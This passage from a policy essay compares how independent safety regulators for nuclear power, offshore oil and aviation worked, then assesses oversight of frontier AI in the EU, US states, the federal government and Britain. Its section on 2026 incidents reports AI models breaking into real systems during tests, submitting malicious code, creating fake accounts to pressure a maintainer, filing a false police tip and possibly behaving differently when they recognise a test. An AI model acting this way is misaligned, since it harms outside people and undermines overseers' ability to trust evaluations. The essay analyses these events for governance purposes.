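In June 2026 the Supreme Court weakened such laws further by ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not restrict the president's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that presidents can now remove the heads of most independent regulators at will. The fixed term that the Deepwater Horizon commission wanted for the head of offshore safety would therefore give little protection today. Japan's commissioners still have that protection, so whether the same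 design works can depend on the country.

Britain's reform lasted even though it didn't start as a statute. The prime minister agreed to move responsibility from one minister to another, regulations followed in 1992, and the HSE was still overseeing offshore safety in 2018. It probably helped that the oil companies wanted a single regulator. Their association had proposed one to Cullen's inquiry, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations*. The US offshore industry, by contrast, had never considered the split necessary and had little reason to defend it.

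Norway's safety authority also survived, but the petroleum and energy ministry became its parent ministry in summer 2023, according to Havtil's *Sikkerhet og ny energi i fokus på norsk sokkel*. Energidepartementet's *Supplerende tildelingsbrev til Havindustritilsynet for 2026* (2026) shows that the Energy Ministry now allocates its budget. A statute makes a regulator harder to abolish, but a government can still change who directs, funds or leads it.

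### Mandates and careers

Separating promotion from safety did not by itself make the NRC a demanding regulator by 1979. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the agency's work, including among key officials below the top. One serving NRC commissioner thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The President's Commission wanted a new head from outside the agency who could bring in "new blood". Soon afterwards, GAO's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* similarly criticised the agency for relying too heavily on its predecessor's policies and procedures.

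A new agency can therefore keep the old one's habits, while an agency that looks combined can be divided internally. Norway's directorate kept safety and resource management in separate divisions that answered to different ministries. The US bureaus had separate names and directors but answered to the same assistant secretary. *Supervision of Offshore Oil and Gas Exploration and Production* (2021), a comparison of four countries' offshore reforms, calls the separation of economic from risk regulation the "functional separation criterion". It then uses the wider theory of independent regulators to examine what else independence requires.

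Reforms may be effective only if the people who do the checking don't depend on the industry for pay and promotion. This explains a good deal about Boeing and about the officials METI lent to Japan's old regulator. It explains much less about Britain or the NRC, where inspectors worked for the government and still missed serious problems.

Public employees can also struggle to make their own managers listen. In 1977, operators at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, cut off emergency cooling water during an incident. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that an inspector at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission spent about five months in 1978 trying to get the agency to take this seriously. He eventually went directly to two commissioners, who thought his complaint deserved more investigation. A week after they met him, operators at Three Mile Island made a similar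 mistake.

Britain also kept its inspectors, transferring the Energy Department's specialist staff to the HSE. There they assessed whether a company could control its major hazards, rather than looking for faults on a sample of equipment as they had before. If British oversight improved, new methods and powers are a more likely reason than new people.

### When silence means "no"

The new powers came from the safety case, in which the operator shows that it can control its major hazards. From the end of November 1995, no platform or drilling rig, old or new, could legally operate in British waters unless the HSE had accepted its safety case. In the United States, by contrast, Kemeny's commission found no sign that the NRC had systematically considered improving older plants before the accident.

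The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) used its power to refuse safety cases to get changes from offshore operators. Its 1995 report, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, records that by March 1995 it had sent operators 13 notes about problems they had to solve before it would accept a safety case, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. Operators responded with new equipment, more rigorous risk assessments and better fire protection for escape routes. Japan's restart reviews gave the Nuclear Regulation Authority similar leverage over the owners of closed reactors.

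One reactor at Three Mile Island melted down even though the company had needed the NRC's permission to build and operate it. The company did not need complete design plans to get a construction permit. The NRC did its full safety review several years later, when the company had already spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars. Kemeny's commission thought this could make the regulator reluctant to order major changes. The reactor had received its operating licence 13 months before the accident, with several safety issues still unresolved.

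Something similar happened in Norway with Goliat, an oil platform in the Barents Sea. The safety authority allowed it to start up before its safety "had … been properly guaranteed", according to *Investigation of the PSA’s follow-up of health, safety and environment* by Riksrevisjonen, the country's auditor general.

A requirement for approval puts the burden of proof on the company, but the regulator must still be willing to leave an expensive installation idle. Refusing approval is easier before the installation is built. Fixed deadlines, such as the NRC's new ones, also weaken the regulator's position. If it still has questions when the deadline arrives, it must either approve the plant or defend a refusal.

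### Evidence the company controls

Shortly before the accident, the NRC's inspector for the damaged reactor completed an inspection by reading the company's records and interviewing its staff. He did not physically examine any equipment. Kemeny's commission found similar reliance on companies throughout the agency, which often lacked the first-hand information it needed to enforce its rules.

The company also made the first decision about which equipment to label "safety-related", the category the NRC reviewed most strictly. A relief valve central to the accident did not get the label because a second valve could block the line if the relief valve stuck open. The second valve did not get it either, because the relief valve was in front of it. Under the 2020 Act, a manufacturer can similarly influence what the FAA examines by rating a failure as less serious than it is.

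Norway's regulator had also trusted companies to correct faults it had found. According to Havtil's *Report from the Auditor General call for stricter supervision*, it responded to the auditor general's criticism by promising to check more often for itself and to demand better documentation. Even in Britain, operators wrote the safety cases and commissioned the risk calculations. The HSE could question the results, but it started from the company's account of its own hazards.

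All six reforms therefore depended on company evidence. That dependence explains the failures convincingly, but how much each regulator could verify better explains why some did better than others. Verification matters more as a regulator becomes stricter. Kemeny's commission noted that companies had a strong financial reason not to report problems that could lead to tougher rules. At Hamaoka, tougher questions from the NRA led Chubu Electric to manipulate its data more thoroughly. A government that gives its regulator more power to refuse should also give it more power to inspect the original data.

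### Engineers and inspectors

A regulator can verify only what its staff have the time and knowledge to check. In the Hansard debate on Cullen's report, the opposition spokesman Frank Dobson said that the Energy Department had only eight full-time field inspectors for 217 offshore installations when Piper Alpha exploded. He added that nine of the 46 jobs in its safety section were vacant. Wakeham replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980. The two men were probably counting different jobs. Wakeham admitted that recruitment had been difficult and said the department had raised inspectors' pay by 23% to compete with other employers.

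Cullen agreed that persistent understaffing had made the inspections less effective, but he also doubted whether that type of inspection could ever show how well a company managed safety. More inspectors doing the same work might have found more broken equipment without noticing that the platform's managers were unprepared for a major emergency.

The NRC collected huge amounts of information about incidents at nuclear plants but had no systematic way of looking for patterns. In a survey it commissioned in 1978, most of its inspectors said their procedures were unclear and gave too little technical guidance. The FAA's audits of Boeing's factory failed in much the same way. A regulator needs enough staff to use its legal powers, but a larger staff will not help much if nobody directs it to the main risks.

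The staff cuts proposed for the merged offshore agency are more dangerous than they look on a reorganisation chart, because they would leave all its inspection powers in place but reduce the number of people able to use them.

### What quiet years can prove

When accidents are rare, the absence of a disaster since a reform is weak evidence that the reform worked, though supporters often cite it. Suppose an industry had a 2% chance of a major disaster each year before a reform, or one every 50 years on average. The table gives the chance of no disaster in 15 years, roughly as long as the US offshore bureaus were separate, for different effects of the reform on the annual risk.

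| Effect of the reform | Annual risk | Chance of 15 years without a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Halved the risk | 1% | 86% |
| Changed nothing | 2% | 74% |
| Doubled the risk | 4% | 54% |

Fifteen years without a disaster is weak evidence that a reform worked. If the risk was 2% a year before the reform, there would still be a better than even chance of 15 years without a disaster if the reform had doubled that risk. Someone who initially thought the reform was equally likely to have halved the risk or left it unchanged should be only 54% confident after those 15 years that it had worked. If the risk stayed at 2% a year, it would take about 148 years for the chance of having had no disaster to fall below 5%.

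A disaster soon after a reform does not prove that the reform failed. A reform that halved the annual risk from 2% to 1% would still leave a 14% chance of at least one disaster in 15 years. What investigators found inside the NRC is better evidence about the 1974 split than the meltdown at Three Mile Island.

Smaller accidents and near misses happen often enough to give earlier warnings than major disasters do. In 2018, shortly before the 30th anniversary of Piper Alpha, the HSE warned that some operators had recently come "perilously close to disaster" and needed to reduce gas leaks, according to The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*. A count of major disasters would not have shown this danger. Norway has tracked offshore risk across the whole industry since before the 2004 split, but such figures depend on how fully companies report incidents.

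### Separating structure from everything else

Governments usually introduce new technical rules at the same time as a new regulator, and companies make their own changes after a disaster, so the regulator's effect is hard to isolate. Britain has unusually good evidence on this. The HSE's 1995 evaluation examined 13 installations with enough data to estimate risk before and after planned improvements. Expected deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of that reduction.

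The HSE was evaluating its own programme, using figures from the companies' safety cases, but it wrote that the reduction was unlikely to be due to the safety case rules alone. In a survey of 21 companies, nine said the rules had directly influenced their safety management systems. Most of the others credited Cullen's report. By the end of 1995, the industry had spent between £2.3 billion and £2.6 billion on changes after Piper Alpha, and researchers attributed only about half of this to the safety case rules.

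Some of the spending went on emergency shutdown valves for pipelines, which the Energy Department had required before it lost responsibility for safety to the HSE. Simply comparing British safety before and after the transfer would therefore attribute to the HSE improvements that its predecessor had ordered. The US offshore regulator also tightened its drilling rules before it was split into separate bureaus, and Japan introduced a new regulator and much stricter standards within a year of each other.

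The selection of cases creates another bias. Most of these governments acted after a disaster, when companies were likely to be more careful however they were regulated. Some industries had also been unlucky and would probably have had fewer accidents afterwards without any reform. Six reforms in four countries are too few to separate these effects from differences in technology, courts and political systems. Norway's regulator, the Petroleum Safety Authority, acknowledged in a report on its work in 2011 that no known quantitative method could determine the overall impact of its supervision.

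The best evidence shows how a reform affected particular decisions. Investigators can establish that an operator changed its fire protection because the HSE raised a problem, or that an inspector did not look at a reactor's equipment. It is much harder to establish how many lives were saved or lost as a result.

### The costs of independence and the case for cooperation

Independence can make regulators slower and less well informed. To remain impartial in licensing cases, the NRC's commissioners had adopted strict rules against private contact, which stopped them from discussing those cases with some of their own key staff. The Kemeny Commission thought the agency had applied the rules more strictly than necessary, and that the commissioners had largely cut themselves off from both licensing and management.

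Delay is a more familiar complaint, and Trump's order blamed the NRC for approving too few commercial reactors in recent decades. If a safe reactor never opens, people lose its electricity and may have to rely on fuels that have their own dangers. NRC (2026), the agency's account of its first year under the order, describes a restructured regulator "built for speed without sacrificing safety", but it is much too early to confirm the safety claim from the accident record.

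Strict rules can also distract companies from safety. Kemeny's commission and Cullen both worried that companies would focus on complying with detailed regulations and overlook hazards the regulations did not mention. Cullen therefore preferred rules that set goals and let operators decide how to meet them. By the end of 1995, British companies had spent between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion on the safety case rules, which took this approach, and many managers complained about paperwork. The HSE had forecast that the benefits over 15 years would exceed the costs, mostly because there would be fewer ordinary accidents.

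Norway goes further in relying on companies. The Norwegian government's 2018 white paper *The HSE regime in the Norwegian petroleum industry* argues that leaving detailed decisions to companies encourages innovation, provided they and the authorities trust each other. Engineers may also be more willing to discuss a doubt with an inspector who is not looking for someone to punish. After the Macondo blowout, several foreign investigations recommended Norway and other North Sea countries as models.

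The auditor general's report found that the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway generally followed up incidents and workers' concerns well, but that its supervision had limited effect on companies in the cases examined. The regulator's magazine, *Firmer and Clearer* (2019), acknowledged the finding that the regulator had sometimes been too trusting. According to *Honestly speaking*, a Havtil article defending the cooperative model, the auditor general still supported that model.

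Cooperation in Norway differs from delegation to Boeing in that trade unions take part alongside companies and the state, which gives the regulator a source of information that managers do not control. The regulator also keeps the power to stop work, although its director, Anne Myhrvold, conceded after the audit that it had sometimes used its powers too little. She promised to use formal orders and shutdowns more clearly. In June 2024, about a year after the energy ministry became its parent ministry, the regulator explained why it had rejected Shelf Drilling's application for one of the company's rigs, the trade magazine Offshore reported.

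## How independent is oversight of frontier AI today?

In the European Union, Britain and the United States, no law requires a frontier AI developer to get a regulator's approval before it releases a model. Most places have no certifying regulator that could delegate the work, so developers use their own safety frameworks instead. Each framework states which dangerous abilities the company will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The company writes the framework, does most of the testing and decides whether the results are good enough.

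Governments have begun to add outside checks. The EU has the strongest, because since August 2026 it has been able to inspect models and take them off the market. The US federal government relies on voluntary agreements, and the first state laws mainly require companies to disclose information.

### The European Union's new powers

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, to document their models and inform the companies that build products with them. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a "systemic risk". Developers of models that pose such a risk must also test them for serious dangers, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The developers run and pay for these tests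 themselves.

A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply with the EU AI Act. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Under the code, they should bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

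For the first year, the Commission could not investigate breaches or impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It gained those powers on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR's alert *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also withdraw a model from the EU market, according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026). It can commission independent evaluations that include a model's source code, and The Next Web reports that it can fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

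The Commission therefore doesn't have to rely on a developer's own results, whereas Japan's nuclear regulator relied on the plant owner's at Hamaoka. But a developer, unlike the owner of a closed Japanese reactor, can go ahead without waiting for the regulator, so the Commission has to identify a problem and then act on it.

The European Commission describes technical dialogues with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice" for checking compliance, and planned to continue them after August. These dialogues are a reasonable way for a new regulator to learn about a fast-moving technology, but they could also make the office too trusting, as Norway's offshore regulator sometimes was.

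In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, but the compliance dates for general-purpose models did not change. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using at least 10^26 calculations. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on the risks of each new frontier model. The law does not require outside testing, but developers must disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators.

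Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the office summaries of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to the bill text published by the Legislature. The public can report incidents too. The state exempts incident reports from its public records law, which may make companies more candid but stops outsiders from checking how the office responds.

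The governor had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, the year before. It would have required extensive testing before release and a way to shut models down, according to the Fisher Phillips alert *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. SB 53 has neither requirement. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

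New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to disclose an incident, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with continuing responsibility for the subject and the power to write rules. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the office can also accept federal standards as an alternative for incident reporting.

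Neither state can do much to punish a large developer. MoFo's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, written before the final amendments, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.006% of that revenue. The EU could fine the same company $1.5 billion.

### The federal government's voluntary system

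President Trump has tried to limit state laws like these. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to persuade a court or Congress.

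In June 2026 a bipartisan House draft proposed freezing state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for mandatory audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although one of its two sponsors was a Democrat. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

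The federal government's own system depends on companies' cooperation. Several leading developers agreed in May to give a Commerce Department centre early access to their models, according to the consultancy EY. On June 2 Trump signed an order letting companies offer the government access up to 30 days before a wider release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a model (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The White House finished its testing framework in August but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders could not see what the tests covered.

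On September 29, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks companies to set up:

- controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use;
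- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them too;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

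On December 3 the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls a "nonbinding accord". The companies are to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. By January 31, 2027 they are to form the independent committees and write standards for their internal controls. They have not yet fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). The companies will therefore choose their auditors up to a month before settling what the auditors should check against.

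### Two government institutes

The Commerce Department centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives its budget as $10 million a year. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why.

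Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that closer contact with the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, just as Japan's nuclear regulator gained experienced staff from the industry ministry but also became subject to its influence.

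Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has a budget of roughly $80 million a year. It tests models by agreement with their developers, and it cannot stop a release or compel a company to hand over a model. But it has enough money and staff to design its own tests, and it published an investigation of an embarrassing incident in one of them.

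| | Who tests | Who pays | What access is guaranteed | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Developers, and the AI Office or experts it appoints | Developers for their own tests, the EU for its own | Documents, models and source code on request | Nobody has to approve it first, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California | Developers | Developers | Incident reports and risk summaries, but not models | Only the developer |
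| New York, from 2027 | Developers | Developers | Incident reports and other disclosures | Only the developer |
| US federal government | Developers, CAISSI by agreement, and soon auditors | Developers, including for auditors, and taxpayers for CAISSI | None | Only the developer, under the June order |
| UK | Developers, and the AI Security Institute by agreement | Developers for their own tests, taxpayers for the institute's | None | Only the developer |

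### How the arrangements do on the five tests

The bodies with the clearest mandates are the least able to test AI systems. California's emergency office and New York's financial regulator have no duty to promote AI, but they depend on the information developers send them. The European Commission, the US Commerce Department and Britain's science department can draw on technical experts, but all three also want a successful AI industry. This conflict of interest is milder than the one at the Minerals Management Service.

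On *personnel*, most of the people who check frontier models work for the companies that make them, as Boeing's unit members do. They can identify a danger without being able to stop the product. According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported on the day the companies signed the White House accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's board committees are supposed to give such warnings another route, but their members will still be company directors with a duty to shareholders.

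The EU does best on *evidence*, at least in law. Britain's institute can also produce its own evidence, but only while developers cooperate. The institute knows that a company that dislikes a finding could offer less access next time.

*Refusal* is hard to judge because the EU has had its powers for only four months. In Washington, the government may have more influence than the June order gives it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a legal requirement for approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If developers already wait for the White House's agreement, the White House can delay a dangerous model. But it can also favour one company over another without publishing its reasons, and a company that feels wronged has no formal decision to challenge.

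The EU's rules are also the most durable because the Commission cannot repeal them on its own. State laws will last only if Congress and the courts leave them in place. A president can withdraw an executive order at any time, and a company can leave the accord without breaking the law.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A developer can also change its own framework. Anthropic had committed to pausing if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful company paused, less careful ones would set the pace of development, which could leave the world less safe.

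The argument has some force, because if a rival soon releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a pause may badly hurt the careful company and protect few people. But Anthropic also had competitors when it made the promise, and a commitment to stop matters most when competition makes stopping hard. In November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the February decision, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

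Anthropic could make this decision alone, which matters more for the durability test than whether the decision was right. Boeing, by contrast, needed an act of Congress to escape its crew-alerting deadline. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework, but allows it to change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore prohibits a company from secretly breaking a promise but allows it to withdraw one openly.

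### Who reported the incidents of 2026

Several AI models got into real computer systems during tests in 2026, and the public learned of this mainly because developers disclosed it. Anthropic reported four cases between July 30 and September 9. Its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents, according to Mascellino. Google confirmed a similar case, which The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

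These disclosures count in the companies' favour, since Boeing withheld much less dramatic test results from the FAA. They also show how much outsiders depend on developers to look for problems and admit them. A company that never reviewed its test records would have had nothing to report and might have seemed safer.

Another incident occurred in July 2026 during a test by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off. In October, it published its findings in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) and said no harm had resulted. Anthropic published its own assessment the same month and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

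An independent tester can therefore cause the kind of incident it is looking for, and it too needs someone to report to. But the institute's work produced evidence that a developer might not have sought. When it repeated the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, attacks were no less frequent. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they more often said that they were being tested. Their better results are hard to interpret because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

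In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip, making this the slowest known report. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The company published an account of the incident on October 9, along with other cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. It also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

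A two-month delay is far longer than the 15 days California's SB 53 allows or the 72 hours New York will allow. But SB 53 probably did not require a report. It counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only outside tests designed to provoke this and only if the behaviour materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The EU's definition of a serious incident centres on serious harm, so it would probably not have covered the false tip either.

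A model breaking into a stranger's computer without doing much damage is equivalent to a near miss on an oil platform. A short reporting deadline does little good if the law excludes most incidents that could serve as warnings.

### Licensed private verifiers

Two of the three main bills before Congress in December 2026 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that relies on private, independent verification organisations instead of testing frontier models directly, according to Hashim and colleagues. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The other, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, is less prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both would let the government block dangerous models, and neither would override stronger state laws.

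CAISSI could not test every frontier model thoroughly on $10 million a year. Private verifiers could pay more than the civil service and hire scarce specialists faster. Several verifiers might also try different methods, which would help while nobody knows the best way to test a model.

The main objection is that a verifier may want to please whoever chooses and pays it. If a developer can choose among several, as US offshore oil companies can, it has a reason to avoid the strictest. Congress could reduce the problem by having the regulator assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers. Licensing verifiers would help less on its own, because a regulator is unlikely to revoke a licence if there are few verifiers and developers cannot release models without them.

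The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a release, and the government could limit how quickly a developer's models improved. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, but criticise the 18-month delay before most of its measures would take effect.

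Testing before internal use is an important advantage, because a model can cause harm inside a company before customers see it. But government evaluators would need the skills to question the engineers around them, and companies could offer the best evaluators much higher salaries. All three bills also leave the final decision to the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to promote American business.

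### Audit standards

An audit checks whether a company follows its own procedures and whether its controls work. It can cover matters that a test of one model would miss, such as who can override a safety team or how long the company keeps its records. The White House accord and the June House draft both called for audits of frontier developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the general case that people should not have to accept AI's most consequential outputs on "institutional faith" without verifiable evidence.

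The value of an audit depends on its standard. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework could approve a weak framework. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six companies themselves set the January date for control standards under the accord. The oil industry had a similar role in setting standards for offshore drilling.

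A useful standard would at least guarantee the auditor access to raw test records, including abandoned runs, and to staff without their managers present. It would also require the auditor to send serious findings to the company and a public body at the same time. However, detailed standards may soon be out of date, and companies may concentrate on passing the audit. The FAA's audits of Boeing's factory recorded 68 alleged violations in a year without identifying the procedure that later failed. Unannounced checks on a few important results might reveal more than a long list of required documents.

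### A federal department for AI

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, outlaw superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development. A department would bring together expertise now spread across several agencies, and it could ask Congress for a far larger budget than CAISSI's.

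One objection concerns the ban more than the department. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), published in the magazine Reason, argues that the bill's definitions are broad enough to cover existing systems. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono objects more generally that heavy regulation would sacrifice innovation. He also points out that any bill has to survive a veto from a president who favours light regulation. A bill creating a smaller agency with a narrower task would be easier to pass.

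A department would also be less independent than its size suggests. The president could dismiss its secretary at any time, and a later Congress could add the promotion of American AI to its duties. A separate safety commission would have a clearer mandate, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* its members would probably be no safer from dismissal than a secretary. Its independence from the White House would depend more on whether it had to publish its test results and give written reasons for approving a model.

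## Can AI oversight be designed correctly before a disaster?

Much of AI oversight can be designed correctly before a disaster. Several of the worst weaknesses at the three regulators concerned who paid the checkers, who held the original records and who had to act to stop a project. A government can settle those questions without knowing how an AI system will fail. Test thresholds and technical standards are harder to get right because nobody yet knows which measurements predict serious harm, so regulators will have to revise them often. Unlike an aircraft or a reactor, a frontier AI model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

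### The argument for waiting

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden disaster that draws attention to a neglected problem. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He drew on John Kingdon, who argued that policy changes when a recognised problem, a ready solution and a favourable political mood coincide. A disaster can get the problem recognised and make the mood favourable, as the Macondo blowout did for the long-delayed rule on offshore safety management.

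Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, that AI may need a similar shock. They think rivalry between the United States and China makes binding international rules close to impossible until the consequences of inaction become too severe. They do not want a crisis, but they point out that the Chernobyl disaster led to nuclear safety agreements that the Cold War had blocked.

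A disaster also shows how a system fails. Congress could write precise disclosure duties into the 2020 aircraft act because investigators had reconstructed what Boeing knew about MCAS but had not told the FAA. No comparable accident has yet shown which facts about a frontier model matter most.

Lawmakers who regulate AI before a disaster may not know enough to regulate the right thing. David Collingridge described this problem in 1980. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) quotes his summary: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. According to *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls its version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench weak rules, while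 waiting may expose people to harm.

Current laws already run the first risk. The EU and California decide which models need the most scrutiny partly by how much computing went into training them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, those laws will miss them.

### The argument against waiting

Disasters do not reliably lead to good rules, or to any rules. In *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have produced no significant regulatory change. *Policy Shock*, the book that contains their chapter, covers responses ranging from cosmetic gestures to the reorganisation of whole institutions.

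Birkland, the leading theorist of focusing events, has become more cautious about them. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he called his earlier theory, in which disasters help people learn about the "real" problem, incomplete at best. He now argues that a large disaster becomes a symbol, and each side gives it the meaning that suits its goals. The three reforms partly support his view. Salazar abolished the MMS before any commission had explained the blowout. The 2020 aircraft act closely matched the failures behind the 737 MAX crashes, but the next serious accident began with a repair in a factory.

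Birkland adds that advocates know they have little time after a disaster, so they attach solutions they already have to the new problem. Opponents try to slow the debate until people notice what the solution would cost. So even if only a disaster will create enough political will, it makes sense to draft the rules beforehand. Wilkinson and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and recommend drafting treaties now and giving governments' AI safety institutes formal powers to act in a crisis.

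Some disasters may leave nobody in a position to learn from them. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that predicts human extinction from superintelligent AI, argues that a system able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes first, and that a visible disaster would probably involve a much weaker system. This argument depends on disputed assumptions about what such an AI would do and whether anyone could stop it. Even without those assumptions, regulators may be unable to withdraw an AI system after a disaster. They could ground the 737 MAX after the second crash, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

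Waiting also gives the industry time to grow more powerful. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that early design choices will shape later problems and that the chance to set rules may pass. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that the largest data-centre companies would invest $527 billion in 2026. They also cite a report that technology firms' lobbying spending in Brussels had grown by more than half in four years. Congress gave way on Boeing's crew-alerting deadline when enforcing it would have hurt.

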